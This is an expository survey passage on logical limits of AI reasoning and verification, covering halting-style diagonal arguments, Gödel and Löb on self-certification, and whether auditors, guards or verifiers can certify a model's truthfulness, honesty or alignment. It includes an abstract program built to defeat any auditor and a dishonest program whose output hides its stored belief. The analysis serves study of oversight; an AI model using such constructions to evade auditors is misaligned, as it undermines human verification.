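Panigrahy and Sharan then replace accuracy with a weaker requirement, a form of calibration. Suppose A makes random choices and answers "halts" with probability p when asked about some program. If p is above zero, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p. The same condition applies to the answer "does not halt". They prove that for every calibrated A that always halts, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but A never answers "halts" when asked about it.

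That program runs A on the program's own text many times, to estimate whether p is above or below one half. It uses a statistical procedure that picks the right side with probability at least 0.99, unless p is exactly one half. If p seems to be above one half, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. There are four cases:

| Probability that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is A calibrated? |
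|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1, because the procedure rarely finishes | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | It can be |

So a calibrated A never answers "halts". Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A always abstains, which is slightly too strong, because A could answer "does not halt" a fifth of the time and still be within the tolerance of 0.25.

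This kind of calibration is also much closer to accuracy than it sounds. An ordinary program either halts or does not, so its probability of halting is 1 or 0. If A ever answers "halts" about such a program, it must give that answer at least 75% of the time when the program halts and at most 25% of the time when it doesn't. Anyone could tell the two cases apart by asking A repeatedly. Calibration in the usual sense is measured over many questions, and the theorem does not cover it.

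### Where the human advantage comes from

The human proof depends on the premise that A is accurate, so it matters how people know this. People can prove it for the million-step halting system. Consider a program that runs that system on the program's own text, loops if the answer is "halts", and otherwise stops. The program needs over a million steps to get an answer, so the system abstains and the program then stops. A person can work this out, but a halting system with a high enough step limit would also get it right. The gap is between a weak system and a stronger one, and has little to do with being human.

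Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network. People who trust such a network have proved only that if it is accurate, its Gödel_program halts. Putnam raised the same objection to Lucas. Here the theorem assumes that A is accurate, so these people are right, but they are relying on an assumption they may be unable to check.

A new system, A′, could work like A but also assume that A is accurate. A′ could then correctly answer that A's Gödel_program is well-behaved. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that such additions only move the problem to the new system, because A′ has its own Gödel_program.

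It would be worse for A to assume that A, including this assumption, is accurate. A could then follow the human proof and answer that its own Gödel_program is well-behaved, and giving that answer would make it false. People can safely assume that A is accurate because Gödel_program's behavior depends only on A's answers.

A more promising idea is to let A answer "if I am accurate, this program is well-behaved". That is true of Gödel_program, and the proof is elementary enough for A to find. Users who trust A would then learn from it everything they could have worked out themselves. Panigrahy and Sharan's setup doesn't permit this answer, so it would count as abstaining, but very little would be lost.

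But someone could write another version of Gödel_program that treats the conditional answer just as it treats "well-behaved". If A gave the conditional answer about this version, the program would call itself forever. An accurate A must therefore withhold even the conditional answer, though people who trust A can still prove that the new program halts. For each new form of answer A may give, someone can write a new program that reacts to it.

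Such a program can be written for a person too. Suppose a program shows a mathematician, Alice, the question "Will this program halt?" and waits an hour. It then loops forever if she has answered "yes" and stops otherwise. If Alice never gives a false answer, she can't answer "yes", so the program stops. A colleague who trusts her can prove this in advance. By the definition above, Alice does not have human-level reasoning. The formal theorem doesn't apply to her, because it requires the text of a program that does what she does, but the reasoning is the same.

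Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aim to show only that some problems separate people from accurate, trusted systems, not that human reasoning is superior. That describes their result fairly, but the term "human-level" in their title suggests a broad deficit. The result depends on their definition of the term, under which a system that fails to solve one problem can fall short even if it outperforms every mathematician on every problem that anyone has ever cared about. If "human-level" meant solving at least as large a share of some stated collection of problems as people do, the theorem would not rule it out.

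They defend the definition with an analogy to chess. They argue that if a supposedly human-level system could not solve certain positions that most players could easily solve, it would be missing some part of human thought. This seems right for chess, where a weakness in one position probably extends to similar ones. But a failure on Gödel_program doesn't suggest any such weakness, because defeating a different system requires a different program.

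They also acknowledge that their results concern worst cases, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They still think the barrier is worth knowing about, as Gödel's and Turing's were, and add that programs that call the system may not be far-fetched once systems are used for everything. An AI system that reviews software may well have to review software that calls it. But that software would cause this kind of trouble only if it also did the opposite of the review's conclusion, and few programmers have a reason to write such software.

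### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, argue that a truthful system must abstain even on simple arithmetic if people can phrase the same problem in different ways. They call a system consistent if it gives correct answers to all equivalent sentences, such as "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" They think any human-level AI system must be consistent because people usually are.

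In the theorem, the equivalent sentences are different descriptions of a number. A description is a program that takes a whole number n and outputs a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the number described. For example, one program that describes the number 1 always outputs 1, and another outputs 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Formally, a system reasons consistently if it always answers and, whenever it is right about one description of a problem, is right about all the others. A system that may abstain can also answer "I don't know" to some descriptions.

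In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second, and the goal is to make the total treatment time as short as possible. The solution is to use only the faster treatment. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the patient should have two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the time is equally good.

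This is trivial if the rates are written as fractions. If they are given as programs, a system can compare closer and closer approximations. It eventually finds out which rate is larger if they differ, but it never finds out that they are equal, because the next approximation might always reveal a difference.

A simplified version of the argument shows why a system A that always answers must sometimes be wrong. Let a₂ be 1/2, and describe a₁ by a program that, given n, runs A on this same problem for n steps. The program outputs 1/2 until A answers. Suppose A answers after s steps. If A's plan gives at least half the time to the first treatment, the program outputs 1/2 − 1/2ˢ from then on, and otherwise it outputs 1/2 + 1/2ˢ. These outputs are close enough together to describe a single number, and A has favoured the slower treatment.

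The problem resembles consistent guessing, except that the case the system cannot recognise is equal rates rather than a program that runs forever. In both problems, the system may give any answer in that case, but it must answer. Bastounis and colleagues likewise stress that their problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, so their theorem does not follow from Turing's in the usual way.

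They call the result a paradox because a system can solve the same problems if each comes with only one description. It can store the description of the tie along with an answer, and compare approximations for the rest. A system that must accept every description and always answer is wrong infinitely often. Given a system's code, they can write a question that the system gets wrong. In MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the code.

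A separate checker cannot reliably catch the errors either, even if it has a correct answer. When the rates are equal, there are many correct answers, so an answer that differs from the one it has may also be correct. Every randomised checker does no better than a coin toss on at least one description.

Bastounis and colleagues count a plan as wrong if it is more than 0.1 away from every best plan, no matter how little time is lost. In the simplified version, if A takes 1,000 steps to answer, the two rates differ by 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. A may have chosen the wrong treatment, but no clinic could measure the difference in dose or time. The difficulty also disappears if the rates are written as ordinary fractions or decimals, as they would be on a prescription.

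Bastounis and colleagues let the system abstain so that it can avoid errors altogether. Every system that is never wrong has what they call an "I don't know" function, which equals 1 for each question the system eventually answers and 0 for each question on which it always abstains. For the dosing problem, they construct a system whose function equals 1 exactly when there is a single best plan. The user sets a time limit. If the system finds a difference between the rates within that limit, it answers and gives a proof. Otherwise it answers "I don't know". With enough time, it answers every question except those where the rates are equal.

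The time limit is essential because no program can calculate this function directly. To output 0, it would have to recognise every description of equal rates. A program can list only the questions with the value 1, just as it can list the programs that halt. Without a limit that the user can raise, a system that is never wrong would either run forever on some questions or abstain on some that it could have answered. So, as with the system that searches for proofs, the dosing system's "I don't know" means only that it has not found an answer yet.

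Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy AI system must implicitly compute an "I don't know" function, and that modern AI lacks one. By their definition, every system that is never wrong has such a function automatically, even one that always abstains. Their claim about modern AI therefore means that current models are sometimes wrong, not that they lack a component somebody could add.

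In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) uses the theorem to argue for tests that reward AI models for abstaining. He does not apply it directly to language models, because they may not reason consistently in the required sense. Ravikumar also distinguishes the "I don't know" function from the practical method of abstaining when a model's confidence is too low. A calibrated model that answers whenever it is at least 95% confident can still be wrong in up to one answer in 20. The dosing system is never wrong, because it waits until it has found a difference between the rates. With enough time, it abstains only on questions where any way of dividing the time would have been right.

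## Can a system certify its own truthfulness?

If Peano arithmetic is sound, a system that answers only when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic never states a falsehood. A user who doubts that Peano arithmetic is sound might ask the system to prove it. The system would have to abstain because of two theorems about what a theory can prove about itself.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

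Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. The theorem is that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of this theorem for theories that include IΣ₁, a fragment of Peano arithmetic that allows induction only for simple statements.

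A sound theory is consistent, so a theory that could prove its own soundness could also prove its own consistency. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows how little of its own soundness T can prove. Let Prov(S) be the arithmetical sentence "T proves S". The theorem is that if T proves "if Prov(S), then S", then T proves S.

The proof relies on three conditions, which Grobner (2026) lists in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*:

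- Checking: if T proves S, then T proves Prov(S), because T can check the proof by calculation.
- Chaining: T proves that if Prov(A) and Prov(if A, then B), then Prov(B).
- Self-checking: T proves that if Prov(S), then Prov(Prov(S)).

Suppose that T proves "if Prov(S), then S". The diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence L that amounts to "If T proves this sentence, then S". More exactly, T proves that L holds if and only if Prov(L) implies S. The rest takes five steps:

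1. T proves "if L and Prov(L), then S". By checking and chaining, T also proves "if Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)), then Prov(S)".
2. By self-checking, Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L)), so T proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(S)".
3. We supposed that T can get from Prov(S) to S, so T proves "if Prov(L), then S".
4. This is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
5. By checking, T proves Prov(L). With step 3, it proves S.

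Gödel's theorem is the case where S is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, "T is consistent" amounts to "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". If T proved this conditional, it would also prove 0 = 1.

Tarski's theorem implies that a system reasoning in a consistent theory T can't express "whatever I prove is true" as a single sentence of T. It has to make the claim about one sentence at a time. It can prove "if I prove Goldbach's conjecture, then it is true" only if it can already prove the conjecture, in which case the assurance adds nothing.

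The system can still certify any particular proof. For every number n and sentence S, T proves "if n codes a T-proof of S, then S". If n codes a proof of S, T proves S. If it doesn't, T can verify this by calculation. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits this observation to Gödel. But the system can't provide a general assurance about proofs it hasn't produced yet.

### The knower paradox

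A system might claim to know things by observation or expert testimony as well as by proof. It might then hope to know, at least, that whatever it knows is true. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that this leads to a contradiction under modest assumptions. Consider the sentence D:

> I know that this sentence is false.

De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, set out three assumptions:

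1. If I know that D is false, then D is false.
2. I know assumption 1.
3. If "D is false" follows from assumption 1, and I know assumption 1, then I know that D is false.

If D is true, I know that D is false, so by assumption 1 D is false. D therefore can't be true, so it is false. This reasoning uses only assumption 1, which I know, so I know that D is false. But that is what D says, so D is true.

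The contradiction doesn't depend on how the system acquires its knowledge. Chalmers argues against Penrose that merely believing in one's own soundness is enough to produce it, and *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) makes the same point.

*Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) shows that weakening assumption 2 can resolve the paradox without weakening the principle that the system knows only truths. The system is then as truthful as before, but it doesn't know that it knows only truths.

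Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, shows how a system can keep something close to assumption 2. His theory has a separate predicate for truth, and it proves that everything the system knows is true. But this predicate doesn't always behave like the ordinary word, because for some sentences the theory can't prove that if the sentence is "true", then things are as it says.

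### What a self-issued certificate would be worth

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence even without Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem implies that, among theories that meet its conditions, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so anyone who found such a proof should stop using the theory.

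Gödel's theorem was a more serious problem for David Hilbert, who in the 1920s hoped to justify powerful mathematics using only a few elementary assumptions. If T can't prove Con(T), no part of T can prove it either. So any proof that T is consistent must use an assumption that T can't prove, whether the proof comes from a person, another program or the system that reasons in T. The partial ways around the theorem either make such an assumption or give a weaker guarantee.

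### Stronger theories

The simplest extra assumption is Con(T) itself. Adding Con(PA) to Peano arithmetic (PA) gives a theory PA₁, which trivially proves that PA is consistent. Adding Con(PA₁) to PA₁ gives PA₂, and so on. If PA is sound, so are all these theories, and each can prove the consistency of those below it but not its own.

In 1939 Turing extended such hierarchies beyond the finite levels. He showed that if a property can be checked by calculation and every number has it, some theory in the hierarchy proves this. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger addition at each level, a reflection principle under which, if the theory below proves of each number individually that it has a property, then every number has it. With this addition, the hierarchy proves every truth of arithmetic.

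This doesn't get around the first incompleteness theorem, because the levels beyond the finite ones can be described in many ways, and no program can pick out all the right descriptions. A simpler example shows how a description can have an answer hidden in it. Let the axioms of a theory U be those of PA, plus the false equation n = n + 1 for every number n that is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A program can recognise these axioms. If the conjecture is true, they are exactly the axioms of PA.

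A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would make U inconsistent, so PA plus Con(U) proves the conjecture in a few lines. But nobody should trust this proof without first knowing that U is consistent, which requires knowing that the conjecture is true.

A builder could use one system to certify another in this way, but someone would still have to trust the theory at the top. That theory always assumes more than the theories it is used to certify, so a proof in it won't reassure anyone who doubts those theories.

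### Parts of a theory, and short proofs

A theory may be able to prove that parts of itself are consistent. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property its language can express. It proves the consistency of each theory that uses only finitely many of them. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) attributes this result to Andrzej Mostowski. So a builder who restricts a system to a fixed, finite list of these axioms can prove in Peano arithmetic that the system's theory is consistent.

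Peano arithmetic can prove that, for every finite list of its axioms, it proves the list consistent. It can't conclude from this that every such list is consistent, because Löb's theorem blocks the step from "this is provable in Peano arithmetic" to "this is true". Since every proof uses only finitely many axioms, that conclusion would amount to a proof that Peano arithmetic as a whole is consistent.

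A theory T can also prove, for any given n, that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with n symbols or fewer. Call this sentence Con(T, n). T could prove it by checking every string of up to n symbols, but the number of strings grows exponentially with n. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 binary digits.

Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether much shorter proofs exist, and Pavel Pudlák later found them. Pudlák (2020) states in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* that a program can write T-proofs of Con(T, n) in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The result holds for a large class of theories, and Grobner notes that Pudlák's work also gives such bounds for Peano arithmetic and set theory. If the power were 2, the proof for n = 1,000 would have roughly a million symbols.

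Friedman also proved that the length of these proofs must grow at least as fast as some positive power of n, according to Pudlák (2016) in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. Gödel's theorem follows from this, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If T proved Con(T), it could prove Con(T, n) by substituting n into the general result. That proof would need only about as many symbols as n has digits, which is below Friedman's lower bound when n is large.

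If a system never writes proofs longer than a trillion symbols, its own theory can, in principle, prove that none of them will end in 0 = 1. That proof may be longer than any proof it covers, and a higher limit requires a new one. As usual with self-certification, the proof alone doesn't show that the theory is trustworthy, because an inconsistent theory T also proves Con(T, n) for every n.

Pudlák conjectures that T has no comparably short proofs about the stronger theory T + Con(T). If he is right, a system that reasons in T can't use short proofs to provide even this limited certificate for a successor that reasons in T + Con(T).

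### Weaker arithmetics

Another option is to weaken the theory until Gödel's theorem no longer applies. Dan Willard studied theories with an axiom that amounts to "this theory, including this axiom, is consistent". Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic produces a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) reviews theories weak enough to include the axiom without becoming inconsistent.

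Some of them can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product. They can still express "z is the product of x and y", but they can't prove that there is always such a z. This matters because repeated multiplication quickly produces enormous numbers. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives a number with more than 10³⁰ binary digits, while doubling it a hundred times gives one with only 102. Roughly speaking, a theory without a quick way to reach such large numbers can't carry out Gödel's argument about the codes of its own proofs.

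These theories also use a method of proof that lacks the rule for deriving "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". Some of Willard's other theories keep that rule, but they can't prove that every number has a successor.

Willard's theories keep a lot of useful mathematics. They can prove versions of all the theorems of Peano arithmetic of the form "every number has property P", where a calculation can check whether a given number has P. He argues that solving practical problems, such as global warming, doesn't require short proofs that gigantic numbers exist. That seems right, but the theory's proof of its own consistency is still uninformative. It is one line long, because the claim is an axiom. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's separate proof, from outside the theory, that adding it causes no contradiction.

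### Consistency as a list

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. He argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of Peano arithmetic. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Con(PA) holds in such a structure only if none of its numbers, including the extra ones, codes a proof of 0 = 1, even though every real proof has an ordinary number as its code.

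He therefore replaces Con(PA) with an infinite list of sentences: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. A proof of the whole list has two parts. The first is a program, the selector, that takes any n and writes a proof in Peano arithmetic of the sentence about n. The second is a proof, also in Peano arithmetic, that the selector always succeeds.

Given the code of a proof, Artemov's selector computes how complex the proof's sentences are. Peano arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, so the selector picks a suitable definition and uses it to show that every line of the proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be one of the lines. Artemov concludes that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

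His critics accept the mathematics but dispute what it shows. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objected that one can prove something very similar about an obviously inconsistent theory, Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. For every number n, this theory proves that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. If n doesn't code such a proof, the theory can show this by calculation. If n does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n doesn't code such a proof.

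Artemov (2019), replying in the same exchange, called this a misunderstanding of his proposal. He also requires an informal proof that explains why no derivation ends in 0 = 1, and no such proof would work for an inconsistent theory. This requirement answers Heck's example, but the reassurance then comes from the informal proof, which someone has to judge. A person who doubts the axioms of Peano arithmetic will doubt that proof too.

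Gadsby's results show how little the formal part establishes. He proves that a theory T has a selector proof that another theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivially true. Gadsby doesn't take a side in the philosophical dispute.

Artemov's selector shows that, for every n, Peano arithmetic proves that n doesn't code a contradiction. To conclude that no number codes one, we must also trust what Peano arithmetic proves. Peano arithmetic couldn't combine its results about finite lists of axioms because it can't take this same step.

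Even if we accept Artemov's definition, the certificate doesn't guarantee truthfulness. Gadsby notes that the selector construction works for a wide range of theories in the language of arithmetic, including some that prove their own inconsistency, such as Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". A system reasoning in this theory could issue the same formal certificate while asserting a falsehood.

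### Löb's theorem and generative models

Majumdar considers a sequence of expanding generative systems, each of which reasons in a formal theory that contains the previous system's theory. Only one of his conclusions is about self-certification. He uses Löb's theorem to argue that a system cannot in general prove that everything its theory proves is true, unless it moves to a substantially stronger theory. His conclusions about diminishing returns, undecided sentences and the definition of truth rest on other arguments, which do not involve self-certification.

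He writes the certificate as a single formula, "for every φ, if the theory proves φ, then φ". Arithmetic can't express this in one sentence, but Löb's theorem supports his conclusion if we read the certificate as a separate claim about each φ.

The conclusion also allows each system in the sequence after the first to certify the one before it, though none could certify itself. Majumdar lets the theories grow, so the second system's theory could include the assumption, stated one sentence at a time, that the first system's theory is sound for arithmetic.

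Majumdar's definitions also don't support his inference that a system can't solve the task of settling a sentence its theory leaves undecided. He counts a task as solved if the system produces a valid solution. He assumes that the system solves every task its theory settles, but not that it solves only those tasks. For example, a language model whose formal theory is Peano arithmetic could correctly output that Peano arithmetic is consistent, perhaps because its training data included a textbook that states this. The model's theory can't prove the statement, so the user would need some other reason to believe it.

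## Can an outsider verify that a system is truthful or honest?

A system's assurance about itself is weak evidence, so a user may prefer to ask an outside auditor. Truthfulness depends only on what a program outputs, so by Rice's theorem no auditing procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is truthful, even given the program's full text. An auditor can still be right about a particular program, and a developer can still submit a program with a proof that it is truthful.

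### Two small programs

Suppose a program takes a whole number n and prints "n + 1 is greater than n", with the numbers filled in. Nobody could test all of its infinitely many possible outputs, but an auditor who reads the program can see that every output has this form and prove them all true with one line of algebra.

Now let V be any auditing program. The following program defeats it:

1. It runs V on the program's own text.
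2. If V answers "truthful", it prints "2 + 2 = 5".
3. If V answers anything else, it prints "2 + 2 = 4".

V is wrong about this program whether it answers "truthful" or "untruthful". If V abstains, it avoids a mistake, but the program is then truthful and V has failed to certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan use the same technique in their version of Rice's theorem.

This program is a problem only for V. If V abstains, a different auditing program, W, can run V, detect that it abstains and correctly certify the program. But someone could then write another program that causes the same problem for W.

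Catching untruthful programs is easier than certifying truthful ones. An auditor who runs a program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, will eventually see any false sum the program prints. But Rice's work implies that no reliable auditor eventually certifies every truthful program.

### One system or every system

Even if no procedure works for every system, one may work for a particular system. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) correctly concludes that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary function has the property "this function answers factual questions correctly". It then concludes from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can verify that a particular function, f, has this property. This doesn't follow. For example, if f only looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains, an auditor can check the database entries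 and the calculator's code.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) distinguish a proof about one system, such as a verified operating-system kernel, from a procedure that decides whether every program is correct. Engineers can therefore verify a particular system even though no such procedure can exist.

A single system can also be undecidable if it can run any program that users submit, because no method can then predict its response to every input. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably. But an auditor may still be able to prove something about all of a system's responses. Suppose a system runs each submitted program and reports "It stopped" if the program stops. Every report will be true, even though no general method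 can predict which reports the system will make.

Rice's theorem also applies only to a wide enough class of programs. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses it to argue that no procedure can certify artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do well across a very broad range of tasks. But the theorem doesn't cover his agents, because they must stay within a fixed budget of time and memory. Its proof builds a program that runs another program for as long as it takes, which could exceed any such budget.

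### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) ask in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* whether a verifier could tell if an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. They assume that a judge already exists, a program that accepts or rejects any given output. They count a model as aligned if the judge accepts all its outputs. If the judge accepts exactly the true statements, alignment is the same as truthfulness.

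The proof that no program can decide alignment for arbitrary models does not rule out aligned models. A developer can start with a finite set of models proved to be aligned and a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment. A program can then list the infinitely many systems that could be built from them, all of which are aligned. For truthfulness, one of the starting models could be a table of checked facts, and one of the operations could be joining two statements with "and".

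Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that works with any model that halts. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the user receives a fixed, approved output instead. The Peano arithmetic system that abstains unless it finds a proof works much like this, with "I don't know" as the fixed output.

The filter is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Truthfulness poses a further obstacle even when the definition is clear. Amer and colleagues study guards, programs that block or pass a language model's outputs. They prove that if the model can output any string, a guard that never makes a mistake exists if and only if some program can decide which strings are forbidden. No program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are false, so no guard can block all the false ones and pass all the true ones. A guard that blocks every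 false sentence must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. A perfect guard is possible for sentences about addition alone, because a program can decide which of those are true.

Melo and colleagues sometimes claim more than they prove. They write that a system's other properties become decidable once it is guaranteed to halt. This holds only if its inputs have a fixed maximum length, so that an auditor can run the system on all of them. If inputs can have any length, Rice's result applies even to programs that halt on every input.

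### Hard to check, but not undecidable

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies Rice's theorem only to Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For those models, the argument relies on NP-hardness, which concerns how long a check takes.

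In a feed-forward network, the input passes once through a fixed series of layers. An auditor may want to know whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output. Such an input is easy to check once found, but finding one or showing that none exists can take a very long time. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for a common type of network when linear inequalities define the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve a wide range of other search problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

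Agarwal goes too far in extending this to every non-trivial property that depends only on a network's outputs. "Outputs 0 when the input is 0" is such a property, and an auditor can check it by running the network once. For unrestricted programs, even this property is undecidable, because the program might never halt.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies networks with only four units per layer that run repeatedly, using each output as the next input. It shows that estimating the worst output to within a fixed margin is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. With a limit, the problem is NP-hard or harder, depending on how one writes the limit.

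Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal's results and several others. One is a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst cases require exponentially large memory. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems and narrow properties may be easy to verify. The paper therefore argues that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, which is a weaker claim than its title.

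A guarantee about one system must cover every input that system might receive, including rare ones, but it need not cover other systems. Großmann defends the use of worst-case results by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases, which confuses difficult inputs with difficult systems. The hardness results concern the most difficult systems an auditor might receive, and a developer can avoid these by choosing a system that is easy to check. The theorems do not establish whether such a system could be as versatile as a large language model.

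### Asking questions and reading code

Agarwal also argues for a trilemma: a verifier can have any two of the following properties, but not all three. It can be sound (it certifies no misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one) or tractable (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size). For properties that are NP-hard to check, the trilemma holds unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A verifier that gives up completeness can be fast and never wrong, but it must sometimes abstain.

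Agarwal offers a second argument for the trilemma that doesn't depend on NP-hardness. A fast verifier can test a system on only finitely many inputs, and another system might match it on all of those but differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the system outputs 1 if the input is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A verifier that tests no input between 0.04 and 0.06 can't tell an aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 from a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06.

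This is correct for an auditor who can only ask the system questions. But the threshold is a number in the system's code, so an auditor who can read the code doesn't need to run any tests. Under Agarwal's definition, the verifier has access to the whole system, but the proof assumes the verifier can use only the system's answers.

Agarwal's experiment has a similar weakness, because it shows a limit of one method and not of every fast verifier. The experiment tests whether a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units outputs at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that never certifies wrongly could certify up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for 64% or more. However, the hidden units divide the plane along at most 32 straight lines, into no more than 529 pieces, and the output is a linear function of the inputs on each piece. An auditor could therefore settle the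 question exactly by checking the output at the corners of the part of each piece that lies inside the square.

Verification is a serious problem for the many auditors who have no access to a system's code. Even with full descriptions, nobody can always work out how much testing is enough. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of agents of the kind it studies, a test length such that agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on all inputs. The researchers had trained networks that reached their test limits of 1,000 or 5,000 digits. To go beyond testing, they extracted simpler controllers from the networks and verified those.

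### Finite hardware and systems that change

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that confining AI to finite hardware doesn't remove the trilemma. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a set of points joined by arrows. A program can check every case to determine whether a logical sentence is true in one given finite structure, but Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all and only the sentences that are true in every finite structure. His proof encodes the complete run of a machine as a finite structure, so that a certain sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts.

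Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations. He argues that Melo and colleagues' proposal to use only machines that halt is therefore not enough, because a universal certificate must cover every configuration. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all sentences. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular safety property holds on hardware of any size, just as we can prove that a sorting program works on lists of any length. An auditor of one machine also doesn't need a universal certificate. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking a single machine is decidable, though he warns that it can be impractically slow.

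He also considers systems that modify themselves, using a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves that for some rules, no program can always determine whether a version and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. He infers that even if we know the current version is safe, no program can tell whether the next one will be. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive a lasting certificate.

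His own example shows that the inference fails. In it, "safe" means halting on every input, and the rule produces a successor that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so if we know the current version is safe, we can predict that the next one won't be. The undecidability comes only from not knowing whether the current version is safe.

A system can also keep changing and stay certifiably truthful. Suppose the million-step halting system doubles its step limit every day. Each version can answer some questions that earlier ones could not, and one short proof shows that no version gives a false answer. An auditor who has to approve arbitrary changes faces an undecidable problem, but a developer can avoid this problem by allowing only kinds of changes that have been proved safe.

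Gumbau Mezquita argues that a more capable AI auditor wouldn't help, because any system able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, and so just as hard to verify. His argument doesn't account for proofs, which a simple program can check even if it could never have found them. He does discuss requiring a system to attach a proof to each action, and notes that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too long.

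*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) shows how much the coverage of such certificates can drop. One certificate, on how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits, is valid whenever a certain inequality holds. The inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries.

### Honesty depends on what is inside

Two programs can give the same outputs even though only one is honest. Suppose one program has a table that lists the chemical symbol for gold as "Au", and prints that entry when asked. Another has a table that lists it as "Ag", but also has an instruction to print "Au" instead. If we treat a program's table as its beliefs, only the first program is honest. Honesty is therefore not a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly.

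Honesty can still be undecidable. Suppose a program's table of beliefs contains "2 + 2 = 4". The program runs some other program P, and prints "2 + 2 = 5" if P halts. It states something it doesn't believe if and only if P halts, so an honesty test that worked for every program would solve the halting problem. The same argument shows that whether a program ever reaches a given internal state is undecidable. Melo and colleagues list that question as an example of Rice's theorem, but its undecidability follows from the halting argument instead.

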